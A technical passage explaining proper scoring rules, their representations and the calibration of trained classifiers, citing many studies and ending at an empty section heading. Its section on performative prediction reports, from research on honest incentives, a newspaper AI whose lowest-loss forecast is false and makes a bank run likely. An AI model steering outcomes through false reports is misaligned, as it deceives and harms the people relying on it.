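The best-known alternative to log-loss is the Brier score, which is (1 − q)² if the label is positive and q² if it is negative. Its expected value is η(1 − η) + (q − η)². Reporting q instead of η therefore increases the expected score by the square of the error, so the Brier score is strictly proper too.

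### A case with true probability 0.7

The table gives the expected loss of several reports when the true probability is 0.7.

| Report q | Log-loss | Brier score | 0-1 loss | Sampled 0-1 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.795 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| 0.6 | 0.632 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.765 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

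If the true probability of an event is 0.7, the expected log-loss and Brier score are lowest when a model reports 0.7 and rise as the report moves away from 0.7 in either direction. The expected 0-1 loss is 0.30 for every report above one half. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) gives the 0-1 loss as a prominent example of a loss that is proper but not strictly proper. An honest report never has a higher expected loss than another report, but training on this loss does not favor 0.7 over 0.6 or 0.99.

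The sampled 0-1 loss, 1 − p, is not proper at all. If one label has probability 0.7 and the classifier reports q for it, the expected loss is 0.7 − 0.4q, which keeps falling until q reaches 1. The expected loss is 0.42 for an honest report and 0.30 for a report of certainty. Because the expected loss is linear in q, its minimum is always at 0 or 1 unless the two labels are equally likely.

Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, call the same loss absolute deviation. With the label y coded as 1 or 0, the loss is |y − q|. They conclude that it estimates the more probable class rather than the class probability. They also show that, among the powers |y − q|ʳ, only the square is proper. When the true probability is 0.7, the best report is about 0.84 for r = 1.5 and about 0.60 for r = 3.

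### Savage's representation

There are infinitely many proper losses, and one geometric construction produces them all. For a fixed report q, the expected loss R(η, q) is a straight line when plotted against the true probability η. At each η, the lowest of these lines gives the minimum expected loss C*(η), which is a concave curve. If the loss is proper, the line for report q touches this curve at η = q and lies on or above it everywhere else, so it is the tangent at that point.

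The construction also works in reverse. We can start from any concave curve C* on the interval from 0 to 1 and draw its tangent at q. The height of the tangent at the right end is the loss if the label is positive, and its height at the left end is the loss if the label is negative:

loss if y = +1: C*(q) + (1 − q)·C*′(q),

loss if y = −1: C*(q) − q·C*′(q).

A tangent to a concave curve never goes below the curve, so no report has a lower expected loss than the honest one. If the curve has no straight stretches, each tangent touches it at only one point, and the loss is strictly proper. This is Savage's representation, though Savage worked with rewards, for which the curve is convex. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains the representation with a picture of tangents to such a curve.

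For the Brier score, C*(η) = η(1 − η). At q = 0.9, the curve has height 0.09 and slope −0.8. The tangent there equals (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 at η = 1 and 0.9² = 0.81 at η = 0. At η = 0.7, the tangent is at 0.25 and the curve is at 0.21. The gap of 0.04 is the extra expected loss from reporting 0.9 when the true probability is 0.7. This gap is a Bregman divergence. For log-loss, C* is the entropy of the label and the gap is the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

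The lowest expected 0-1 loss is min(η, 1 − η), where η is the true probability of the positive class. This curve peaks at one half and is straight on either side, so every report above one half has the same tangent and the same expected loss. The sampled 0-1 loss, which draws the predicted label using the reported probability, has the same curve, but the lines that give each report's expected loss are not its tangents. At η = 0.7, the line for a report of 0.7 is 0.12 above the curve.

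### Every proper loss is a mixture of decisions

Schervish's representation, published in 1989, describes proper losses in terms of the decisions people make with forecasts. Suppose a doctor treats a patient if the reported probability of a disease is above a threshold t. Let an unnecessary treatment cost t and a missed case cost 1 − t. This defines a cost-weighted 0-1 loss:

ℓₜ = t if q > t and the label is negative,

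ℓₜ = 1 − t if q ≤ t and the label is positive,

and ℓₜ = 0 otherwise. (A later section explains how to choose a threshold from actual costs.) Treating has an expected cost of (1 − η)t and not treating has an expected cost of η(1 − t), so treating is better exactly when η > t. An honest report therefore leads to the right decision for every t.

Subject to technical conditions, every proper loss is a weighted mixture of these simple losses:

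loss = ∫₀¹ w(t)·ℓₜ dt, with w(t) ≥ 0.

An honest report minimises every ℓₜ, so it also minimises any such mixture. The loss is strictly proper if every interval of thresholds has positive weight. As *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) explains, the weight is the negative second derivative of Savage's curve, w(t) = −C*″(t).

| Loss | Weight w(t) | Weight at t = 0.5 | Weight at t = 0.01 |
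|---|---|---|---|
| 0-1 | a single spike at t = 0.5 | all of it | 0 |
| Brier | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Log-loss | 1/(t(1 − t)) | 4 | 101 |
| Exponential | ½·(t(1 − t))^(−3/2) | 4 | 508 |

We can check the weight for log-loss in one line. If the label is positive, only thresholds at or above q lead to a missed case, and each costs 1 − t, so the total is

∫ from q to 1 of (1 − t)/(t(1 − t)) dt = ∫ from q to 1 of dt/t = −log q.

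The same calculation with a constant weight of 2 gives (1 − q)², the Brier score.

This explains why log-loss suits many decisions at once. If the true probability is 0.7 and the report is 0.9, only people with thresholds between 0.7 and 0.9 make the wrong decision. For example, someone with a threshold of 0.8 treats the patient when it would be better not to, at an expected extra loss of 0.1. Adding up the extra losses over all thresholds gives 0.154 with the weights of log-loss and 0.04 with those of the Brier score. The 0-1 loss covers only the threshold of 0.5, where the false report adds no loss because someone with that threshold would treat the patient at either probability.

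*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) checked this relation numerically for methods that merge several forecasts into one. For every method, the weighted extra losses over all thresholds matched the excess log-loss to four decimal places.

A model with zero excess log-loss is ideal for every threshold, including those not considered during training. If a restricted model cannot match the true probabilities everywhere, its one set of parameters has to compromise between thresholds. Buja and colleagues warn that the heavy weights of log-loss near 0 and 1 can even lead to poor decisions at both ends.

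The representation is also useful for evaluating forecasters. Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend plotting a forecaster's average cost-weighted 0-1 loss against the threshold, a graph known as a Murphy curve. If one forecaster's curve is below another's at every threshold, that forecaster is better under every proper loss, so there is no need to choose a particular loss to compare them.

In *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026) use the mixture to evaluate language models whose probabilities are hidden. For each yes-or-no question, they draw a random threshold and adjust the model's preference for one answer, so that its output shows whether the hidden probability is above the threshold. This lets them compute one cost-weighted loss, and multiplying it by w(t) gives an unbiased estimate of the full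 loss. The method adds variance, which is at most 1/3 per case for the Brier score. For log-loss, the added variance grows without limit as the probability p of the true label approaches zero, and it is already about 78 at p = 0.01.

### Which scores reveal probabilities?

The surrogate losses discussed earlier apply to real-valued scores, not to probabilities. If the score that minimises the expected loss is different for each probability η, a link function can convert that score back to η.

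The expected exponential loss, η·exp(−s) + (1 − η)·exp(s), is lowest when its two terms are equal, so the best score is half the log-odds, s = ½·log(η/(1 − η)). Minimizing the expected logistic loss instead gives the full log-odds.

| Loss | Best score for η = 0.7 | Best score for η = 0.99 | Probability recovered from the score s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.85 | 4.60 | 1/(1 + exp(−s)) |
| Exponential | 0.42 | 2.30 | 1/(1 + exp(−2s)) |
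| Squared | 0.40 | 0.98 | (1 + s)/2 |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | none, only the more probable label |

The conversion from score to probability has to match the loss. For example, applying the logistic function to the best exponential-loss score for η = 0.7 gives 0.60. With the squared loss, a fitted score above 1 or below −1 corresponds to a probability above 1 or below 0, which is impossible.

The score that minimizes the expected hinge loss is 1 for every η above one half and −1 for every η below it, so probabilities of 0.7 and 0.99 cannot be distinguished from that score. Buja and colleagues describe support vector machines, which use the hinge loss, as apparently the only common method that bypasses the estimation of class probabilities. Losing the probabilities doesn't matter if only the predicted label is needed, and it accompanies the hinge loss's tighter bound on the error rate.

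The link function also affects training. If it is the integral of the weight w(t), which Buja and colleagues call the canonical link, the loss is convex in the score and its slope is the reported probability minus the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. For log-loss, w(t) is 1/(t(1 − t)), which integrates to log(t/(1 − t)), so the canonical link is the log-odds used in logistic regression.

If a model instead combines the logistic function with the Brier score, the slope is that of log-loss multiplied by 2q(1 − q), and the loss is no longer convex. When the model gives the true label a probability of only 0.01, the slope is about 0.02 in magnitude, compared with 0.99 for log-loss. Gradient descent therefore corrects confident mistakes much more slowly under the Brier score.

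### Log-loss or Brier score?

Brier proposed the squared score in 1950, and Good proposed the logarithmic score in 1952. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), McCarthy characterised proper scores for a finite number of outcomes in 1956, and Savage used them as a foundation for subjective probability in 1971. Gneiting and Raftery (2007) published the rigorous version of Savage's representation.

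Log-loss and the Brier score are both lowest on average when the reported probability is the true one, but they can rank other reports differently. When the true probability is 0.7, a report of 0.9 is slightly better than one of 0.49 under the Brier score, with an excess of 0.040 compared with 0.044. Under log-loss, 0.49 is clearly better, with an excess of 0.090 compared with 0.154, even though it leads to predicting the less likely label. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) proves that the two scores disagree over a range of forecast errors.

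The Brier score and log-loss weight errors differently. When the predicted probability q is close to the true probability η, the excess loss is approximately ½·w(η)·(q − η)², where w(η) is the weight. A calculation in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) gives an excess Brier score of 0.01 for an error of 0.1, whatever the true probability. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), on scoring in prediction tournaments, contrasts this uniform penalty with log-loss's harsh penalty near 0 and 1.

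Reporting 0.001 when the true probability is 0.01 has the same excess Brier score as reporting 0.491 when the true probability is 0.5, but about 87 times the excess log-loss. The larger penalty seems right if the event is a rare disaster, because the report understates the risk by a factor of ten.

*Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) compares log-loss with the Brier score for an event with a true probability of 0.001 and argues that the choice between them should reflect the task. Compared with an honest report, reports of 0.0005 and 0.0015 raise the expected Brier score by the same amount, but the underestimate raises expected log-loss about twice as much as the overestimate. Always reporting zero raises the expected Brier score by one in a million but makes expected log-loss infinite.

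An infinite loss can make a comparison useless. Dimitriadis and colleagues evaluated one-day-ahead forecasts of solar flares from 2016 and 2017.

| Source of the forecasts | Brier score | Log-loss | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration | 0.144 | 0.449 | 20.5% |
| Royal Observatory of Belgium | 0.172 | 0.515 | 26.3% |
| Korean Space Weather Agency | 0.184 | infinite | 27.3% |
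| Trinity College Dublin | 0.193 | 0.587 | 27.5% |

The Korean forecasts come third on the Brier score and the error rate but last on log-loss, where their average is infinite because at least one outcome occurred after being given a probability of zero. The economist Reinhard Selten, whom Dimitriadis and colleagues quote, objected that under log-loss such a forecast is "an unforgivable sin". His objection is persuasive when the zero comes from rounding, but weaker when someone will stake a great deal on the event being impossible.

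*Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) notes that when language models state their confidence in words or numbers, the values often cluster near 0.95 or 1. A report of 1 has infinite log-loss if it is wrong. The paper's experiments raise any report below 0.000001 to that value and lower any report above 0.999999 to that value, so the log-loss of one forecast never exceeds about 13.8. The capped loss is still proper but no longer strictly proper, because all reports beyond the same limit have the same loss.

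A slightly different repair makes the loss improper. *AlphaBet* (2026), on training language models to forecast events, considers raising only the probability of the outcome that occurred to at least 0.001. The loss for reporting zero is then about 6.9 if the event happens and zero if it doesn't. For any true probability below about 0.0027, reporting zero has a lower expected loss than reporting the truth. The Brier score is bounded, so it needs no such repair.

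Another advantage of log-loss is that it is local, meaning that it depends only on the probability given to the label that occurred. With two labels every loss is local, because one probability determines the other. The Brier score is not local with three or more labels, because it adds up the squared errors for all of them. If the first label is correct, probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give a Brier score of 0.50, whereas probabilities of 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26 give 0.41. The second forecast gets the better (lower) score even though it gave the correct label a lower probability.

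With three or more labels, log-loss is the only strictly proper loss, apart from changes of scale and added constants, that is local, meaning that it depends only on the probability given to the label that occurred. Gneiting and Raftery report that Bernardo defended locality in 1979, arguing that no other probability should count. They consider this debatable, since atmospheric scientists prefer scores that give credit for near misses. A temperature forecast that is one degree off is better than one ten degrees off, but the case for crediting near misses has less force for unordered labels such as "cat" and "truck".

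The other advantage is additivity, which *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) includes in its case for log-loss. Suppose a forecaster gives two independent events probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9, and both occur. The two log-losses add to 0.329, which is also the log-loss of the joint probability, 0.72, so scoring the events separately or together gives the same total. Additivity also lets developers of language models compute the log-loss of a text by adding the log-losses of its successive words or word fragments.

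With base-2 logarithms, log-loss also measures, in bits, how much information the outcome provided. The Brier score has no comparable interpretation, but it is bounded and less sensitive to a few extreme forecasts.

A strictly proper loss guarantees that the ideal model reports the true probabilities. Sarkar (2026) stresses in *Structured Proper Loss Geometries for Multiclass Classification* that this guarantee does not determine how accurate or calibrated a model is after training on limited data.

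### When the forecast changes the outcome

All these proofs hold the true probability η fixed while the report q varies. This is reasonable for the label of a photograph, but a public forecast of heavy traffic may lead drivers to take another route and so change η. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, point out that McCarthy explicitly assumed in 1956 that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast can influence the event.

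Let f(q) be the probability of the event after a forecaster has reported q. An honest report is then a fixed point, where f(q) = q. The expected loss splits into two parts:

expected loss = C*(f(q)) + cost of reporting q when the truth is f(q).

In the usual setting, the entropy part of the expected log-loss doesn't depend on the forecaster's report. When the report can influence the outcome, the forecaster can lower the entropy by making the outcome more predictable, and a false report that does this may have a lower expected loss than an honest one.

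Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI system that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money after seeing the forecast. In the example,

f(q) = q − 1.5·(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9),

so there are three honest reports, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Their expected Brier scores are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. But the lowest expected Brier score, 0.054, comes from reporting that a run is certain, which raises its probability to 94.6%. Under log-loss the best report is about 0.97, when the true probability is about 0.94. Both losses therefore favour a report that is false and also makes a bank run very likely, although an honest report of 0.1 was available.

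For the Brier score, setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero shows how large the error is at any best report strictly between 0 and 1:

f(q) − q = f′(q)·(1 − 2q)/2.

The derivative f′(q) measures how strongly the report influences the event. If f′(q) = 0.2 and the best report is 0.8, the true probability is 0.74. The two are equal only if the report has no influence at that point or is exactly one half.

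Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for every strictly proper loss, there are situations where a report can influence the outcome and the only honest report has a higher expected loss than some other report. In their simulations with the quadratic score, errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common, though the setting was artificial. When there are two outcomes and the report has limited influence on them, a specially designed loss can bring the best report as close to honesty as desired. They prove that no loss can do this when there are more than two outcomes.

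Changing the training procedure can help even when no change to the loss would. One such procedure fits each new forecast to the outcomes that followed the previous one, treating those outcomes as fixed, so the forecaster isn't rewarded for influencing them. Oesterheld and colleagues show that any forecast this procedure leaves unchanged is honest.

Sometimes no honest report exists, because announcing a forecast changes the outcome and makes the forecast wrong. Boeken and colleagues describe a forecast of many Covid-19 infections that leads the government to impose social distancing, which prevents the infections. If the forecast is low, the government does nothing and infections rise. They propose forecasting infections separately with and without distancing. Both forecasts can then be correct, because the announcement affects infections only through the government's choice.

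Even then, the usual proper losses can fail to reward honest probabilities, because the forecaster may still gain by steering the government towards the option with the more predictable outcome. Boeken and colleagues suggest scoring the forecaster on an unbiased estimate of the divergence between the forecast and the distribution of outcomes that follows it. This removes the first part of the expected loss, so making the outcome more predictable no longer improves the score.

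## Does training on log-loss produce calibrated predictions?

Training on log-loss often produces nearly calibrated predictions, but it guarantees calibration only under conditions that many models don't meet. The true conditional probabilities are calibrated and have the lowest expected log-loss of any predictor. Training, however, searches a restricted class of models, which may not contain the true probabilities. It also uses a finite dataset, so a model that fits the training data very well may give poor probabilities on new cases.

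The user guide for the software library scikit-learn states that logistic regression gives well-calibrated predictions by default because it optimises log-loss directly. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) cites this as an example of a common belief that is false in general.

### Calibration error is one part of the loss

The expected value of any proper loss splits into three parts. Take all the cases to which a model gives the forecast q, and let c be the fraction of them that are positive. The model is calibrated if c = q for every forecast. Let d(η, q) be the extra expected loss from reporting q when the true probability is η, which for log-loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Then

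expected loss = average of d(c, q) + average of d(η, c) + average of C*(η),

where C*(η) is the lowest expected loss at an input. The first part is the calibration error. The second is the information lost when the model gives the same forecast to inputs with different true probabilities. The third is the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows η.

*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) illustrates the split with two equally common inputs, one with η = 0.9 and the other with η = 0.1. The table shows this split for the log-loss of four models.

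| Forecasts for the two inputs | Calibration error | Information lost | Irreducible | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| 0.98 and 0.02 | 0.084 | 0 | 0.325 | 0.409 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.368 | 0.325 | 0.693 |
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.087 | 0.368 | 0.325 | 0.780 |

The constant forecast of 0.5 has no calibration error, but its log-loss is more than twice the lowest possible. The overconfident model in the second row is miscalibrated but far more informative. Changing its forecasts to 0.9 and 0.1 after training would remove all of its excess loss. The constant forecast can't be improved this way because it is the same for every input.

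The last part of the loss is irreducible only for a given set of features. A new medical test, for example, might distinguish between patients whose records are otherwise identical. Many authors combine the second and third parts into the refinement error, which is the loss that would remain after correcting every forecast q to its actual frequency c.

### A miscalibrated logistic regression

Błasiok and colleagues give an example in which logistic regression is badly miscalibrated even with unlimited data. The example has one feature, x, and two equally common labels. x is uniformly distributed between −1 and 3 for positive cases and between −3 and 1 for negative cases. The true probability of a positive label is therefore 0 when x is below −1, one half when x is between −1 and 1, and 1 when x is above 1.

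Logistic regression has to fit these two steps with a single smooth curve, and the curve with the lowest log-loss is σ(1.45x). At x = 0.9, the forecast is 0.79, but only half of such cases are positive. Every case with a forecast between 0.19 and 0.81 has a true probability of one half, and every case with a forecast above 0.81 is certain to be positive.

This model has a log-loss of 0.424. Replacing each forecast with the actual frequency would lower it to 0.347, the lowest possible value, so the difference of 0.077 is entirely calibration error. Logistic regression could also have produced a perfectly calibrated model by setting the weight to zero and always forecasting 0.5, but that model has a log-loss of 0.693. Training on log-loss therefore favors the first model, which has some calibration error but gives much more informative forecasts.

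### Calibrated means that no relabelling helps

A relabelling replaces each forecast q with another value κ(q), without using the input. Błasiok and colleagues show that, for every strictly proper loss, a predictor is calibrated exactly when no relabelling lowers its expected loss.

In the proof, cases are grouped by their forecast q. If the model is calibrated, a fraction q of each group is positive, so no other single value κ(q) gives a lower loss for that group. If the model is miscalibrated, some groups have a different fraction c of positive cases, and setting κ(q) = c lowers their loss. The total reduction is the calibration error in the decomposition above.

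This explains why some simple models are calibrated even though their forecasts are far from the true probabilities. A decision tree splits the inputs into groups, called leaves, and gives every input in a leaf the same forecast. Relabelling the forecasts changes only the leaf values, so the result is another tree of the same shape. The tree is therefore calibrated if its leaf values minimise the expected log-loss, although the values that fit a small sample best may still be wrong for new data. Relabelling a logistic regression's forecasts usually gives a model that is not a logistic regression in the same features, so training could not have found it.

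Neural networks can't easily make arbitrary jumps in their forecasts either, so Błasiok and colleagues also prove a version for gentle adjustments. Let h be any function of the forecast with values between −1 and 1 and a slope of at most 1 in either direction, and code the label y as 1 or 0. The smooth calibration error, smCE, is the largest average of (y − q)·h(q) over all such functions. The post-processing gap is the largest reduction in the Brier score from replacing q with q + h(q), where the new forecast must stay between 0 and 1. The two are related by

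smCE² ≤ gap ≤ 2·smCE.

Both halves follow from expanding the square. Replacing q with q + h(q) reduces the average Brier score by

2 × average of (y − q)·h(q) − average of h(q)².

The first average is at most smCE and the second can't be negative, which proves the upper bound. For the lower bound, let h be the function for which the average of (y − q)·h(q) equals smCE. Adding smCE·h(q) to the forecast reduces the score by at least 2·smCE² − smCE² = smCE², because h² is at most 1. If a new forecast falls outside [0, 1], moving it to the nearer endpoint lowers the score further.

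The constant forecast of 0.7 in the earlier table has a smooth calibration error of 0.2, because half the cases are positive. Subtracting 0.2 from the forecast lowers its Brier score by 0.04, which equals the lower bound.

For log-loss, the adjustment applies to the score (the log-odds) and can move it by up to 4 in either direction. If no such gentle adjustment lowers the log-loss by more than 0.0008, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.02. A model can meet this condition even if its log-loss is far above the lowest possible value.

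Błasiok and colleagues suggest, without proving it, why modern neural networks may meet the condition. A gentle adjustment of the score needs only a few extra layers, so if one would noticeably lower the test loss, the developers could probably have found the same improvement by adding layers or training for longer. But the argument depends on the test loss, and training directly minimizes only the training loss. Older image classifiers fitted small datasets almost perfectly, so their test loss was much higher than their training loss. The two losses are much closer for models trained on very large datasets.

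### A guarantee for regularised training

Fujisawa and Futami (2025), in *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error*, prove a guarantee for a common training method on finite data. They minimise the average Brier score plus λ times the squared size of the model, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. On the training data, the result satisfies

smCE ≤ √(λ + ε),

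where ε is how far training stopped above the lowest value of the penalised loss. With λ = 0.0004 and ε = 0, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.02. The bound for new data has two further terms, which shrink as the number of examples grows. A smaller λ improves the fit to the training data but allows more complex models, whose calibration may carry over less well. A similar result holds for log-loss.

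The proof requires that gently relabelling any model in the class gives another model in the class. Fujisawa and Futami check this for kernel methods, which predict from a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples. The requirement holds for one similarity function, the Laplace kernel, but only when there is a single feature, and it fails for the popular Gaussian kernel. The weaker bound they prove for the cases where it fails is too loose to be useful in practice. For the Brier score with a Gaussian kernel, a million examples and 95% confidence, even the best choice of λ only guarantees a smooth calibration error of at most about 0.38.

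The single-feature case is still useful because a model that corrects another model's forecasts has only one input, the original score. In Fujisawa and Futami's experiments with such corrections, the smooth calibration error fell with more examples. They also found that a very strong penalty on kernel logistic regression made every forecast equal to the overall frequency of positive cases. This brought the calibration error close to zero, but the forecasts carried no information about individual cases.

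### Why long training causes overconfidence

Suppose a linear classifier gets every training example right. Doubling its weights doubles every margin, which lowers the log-loss without changing any predicted label. No finite weights minimise the loss, so gradient descent keeps making them larger. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) prove in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the length of the weight vector grows like log t after t steps, while the training loss falls like 1/t. The decision boundary slowly approaches the one that lies as far as possible from the nearest training points.

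Larger weights also increase the loss on misclassified new data. If a test case lies on the wrong side of the final boundary, its margin becomes ever more negative. The logistic loss is almost linear for large negative margins, so the loss on that case grows like log t. A single such case eventually makes the test log-loss rise, even if the error rate is still falling.

The table shows the effect in a simplified example. Every training case has margin r, while 95% of test cases have margin r and 5% have margin −r.

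| Margin r | Confidence | Training log-loss | Test log-loss | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.313 | 0.363 | 5% |
| 2.94 | 0.95 | 0.051 | 0.199 | 5% |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.500 | 5% |

The test log-loss is lowest when the model's confidence matches its test accuracy of 95%. The training log-loss keeps falling as confidence rises past 95%, because the model makes no mistakes on the training data.

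The theorem covers linear models, but Soudry and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained a convolutional neural network on CIFAR-10.

| Epoch | Training log-loss | Validation log-loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 10.4% |
| 200 | 0.02 | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 400 | 0.002 | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 0.0001 | 1.01 | 8.9% |
| 4,000 | 0.00003 | 1.18 | 8.9% |

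Soudry and colleagues conclude that developers should decide when to stop training by watching the validation error rate, not the validation log-loss. That is sensible for someone who only needs labels, but for someone who needs probabilities, the network is much worse at epoch 4,000 than at epoch 50 unless its confidence can be corrected after training.

### Temperature scaling

The usual correction is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues introduced for this purpose in 2017. It divides all of a trained network's scores by one number T, the temperature, before softmax turns them into probabilities. Developers choose the T that minimises log-loss on held-out data, without changing the network. A temperature above 1 lowers the model's confidence, and one below 1 raises it. Dividing by a positive number doesn't change which score is highest, so the predicted labels and the error rate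 stay the same.

In the simplified example with r = 10, a temperature of 3.4 lowers the test log-loss from 0.500 to 0.199 and leaves the error at 5%. But temperature scaling can't fix every kind of miscalibration. The logistic regression with two overlapping ranges already has the best possible scale, so the best temperature is 1 and the calibration error remains.

Guo and colleagues measured calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sorted predictions into bins by confidence, took the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaged these differences, weighting each bin by its number of cases. On CIFAR-100, LeNet, a small network from the 1990s, had an ECE of 4.85%, while a 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.53%. Temperature scaling lowered the larger network's ECE to 1.26%. In further tests, deeper and wider networks were less well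 calibrated, as were networks with a weaker penalty on large weights.

More flexible corrections can make calibration worse. Matrix scaling applies a full linear transformation to the scores, which takes 10,100 parameters for 100 labels. Guo and colleagues fitted these parameters on only 5,000 validation images, and the 110-layer network's ECE rose to 25.49%.

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado point out that an average of calibrated forecasts need not be calibrated, so developers who average the forecasts of several models should recalibrate afterward. Suppose two medical tests are each right 80% of the time, make their mistakes independently, and are for a disease that half the patients have. The calibrated forecast from either test alone is 0.8 after a positive result and 0.2 after a negative one. When both tests are positive, the average forecast is 0.8, but 94% of those patients have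 the disease.

### From overconfident to underconfident image models

Guo and colleagues' results suggested that networks would become less calibrated as they became more accurate. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) tested this on 180 image models from 16 families. The Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, two newer designs that don't use convolutions, were accurate and well calibrated on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories. Within most families, larger models were more accurate but slightly less calibrated.

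The amount of training data did not explain the differences between families. Minderer and colleagues compared versions of one convolutional network pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images. After temperature scaling, their ECEs were 1.85%, 1.82% and 1.85%. Longer training made such networks more accurate but less calibrated. Minderer and colleagues suspect that architecture matters most, but they did not establish this.

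*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that the next generation of image models, including ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, were systematically underconfident on ImageNet, whereas Guo and colleagues' networks had been overconfident. ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of images correctly, compared with 81.8% for a Vision Transformer, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was more than twice as high.

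| Network | Data | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | CIFAR-100 | 4.9% | 2.0% | Guo and colleagues |
| 110-layer ResNet | CIFAR-100 | 16.5% | 1.3% | Guo and colleagues |
| 152-layer ResNet | ImageNet | 5.5% | 1.9% | Guo and colleagues |
| Vision Transformer | ImageNet | 3.8% | 2.1% | Hekler and colleagues |
| ConvNeXt | ImageNet | 9.4% | 1.6% | Hekler and colleagues |

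The comparison shows that models trained on a log-loss objective can be either overconfident or underconfident, and that a single temperature fitted to each model corrects most of the error in both cases. The newer models differ from the older ones in architecture, pretraining and regularisation, so the comparison can't identify which of these makes them underconfident.

Temperature scaling works only if future data resemble the held-out data. Hekler and colleagues also tested the models on images with added blur, noise and other damage. Damage lowered accuracy more than confidence, which partly cancelled the newer models' underconfidence. Temperature scaling fitted on clean images had already removed that underconfidence, so EVA was overconfident on badly damaged images. At the two most severe levels of damage, temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 1.8 and 3.4 percentage points.

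### Why binned calibration error misleads

ECE depends on the choice of bins. Suppose half the cases are certain to be negative and get a forecast of 0.499, while the rest are certain to be positive and get 0.501. With five equal bins, all cases fall into the same bin, where the average forecast and the frequency of positives are both 0.5, so ECE is zero. With ten equal bins, a boundary at 0.5 separates the two groups and ECE is 0.499. The smooth calibration error is only 0.0005, because moving each forecast by 0.001, to 0.5, would make the model perfectly calibrated.

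Chance also inflates expected calibration error (ECE). If a perfectly calibrated model makes 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, the observed accuracy will differ from 0.8 by about 0.03 on average. Because ECE uses absolute differences, these chance errors add up across bins instead of cancelling.

More seriously, calibration error does not measure how informative the forecasts are. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) ranked 21 kinds of classifier on two-label problems with tabular data. On a measure closely related to ECE, a baseline that always forecasts the overall frequency of positives, regardless of the features, had the best average rank.

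*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) judges a correction by how much it lowers a proper loss on test data. A correction only relabels forecasts, so it adds no information about the input and can't reduce the refinement error. Any fall in expected loss must therefore come from a lower calibration error. Merging forecasts that should stay separate loses information, which raises the loss. In the benchmark, methods that sort forecasts into bins did well on ECE but often made the Brier score worse.

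### Does recalibration help current models?

*CalArena* covers nearly 2,000 model-dataset combinations. For each correction method, Berta and colleagues report a win rate, the average share of competing methods that it beats on the Brier score. Leaving the model uncorrected counts as one of the methods.

| Models and task | Win rate without correction | Win rate of the best method |
|---|---|---|
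| Older tabular models, two labels | about 0.5 | about 0.6 |
| Recent tabular models, two labels | below 0.5 | above 0.7 |
| Image models, two labels | below 0.2 | above 0.8 |
| Image models, more than two labels | below 0.2 | about 0.95 |

Recalibration clearly helps image models, but the benefit is less consistent on tabular data, where several methods do worse than no correction. With two labels, the best methods apply smooth logistic curves with a few parameters. Win rates measure how often a method is better, but not by how much.

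Manokhin and Grønhaug found that recalibration seldom lowered the log-loss of three strong tabular models, TabICL, CatBoost and Explainable Boosting Machines, and sometimes raised it. All three were among the four best classifiers on log-loss. Across all 21 classifiers, Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to the original forecasts, improved log-loss in only 49.8% of cases. Beta calibration, which fits a more flexible curve, improved it in 67.1%.

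The two studies may disagree partly because they compared the corrected models with different baselines. Manokhin and Grønhaug took the data for fitting each correction out of the training set, so their corrected models had learned from fewer examples than the uncorrected ones. *CalArena* compares the same trained model before and after correction. Its results better isolate the effect of the correction, while Manokhin and Grønhaug's also include the effect of training on fewer examples, which matters to anyone who has no data to spare.

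### When to stop training

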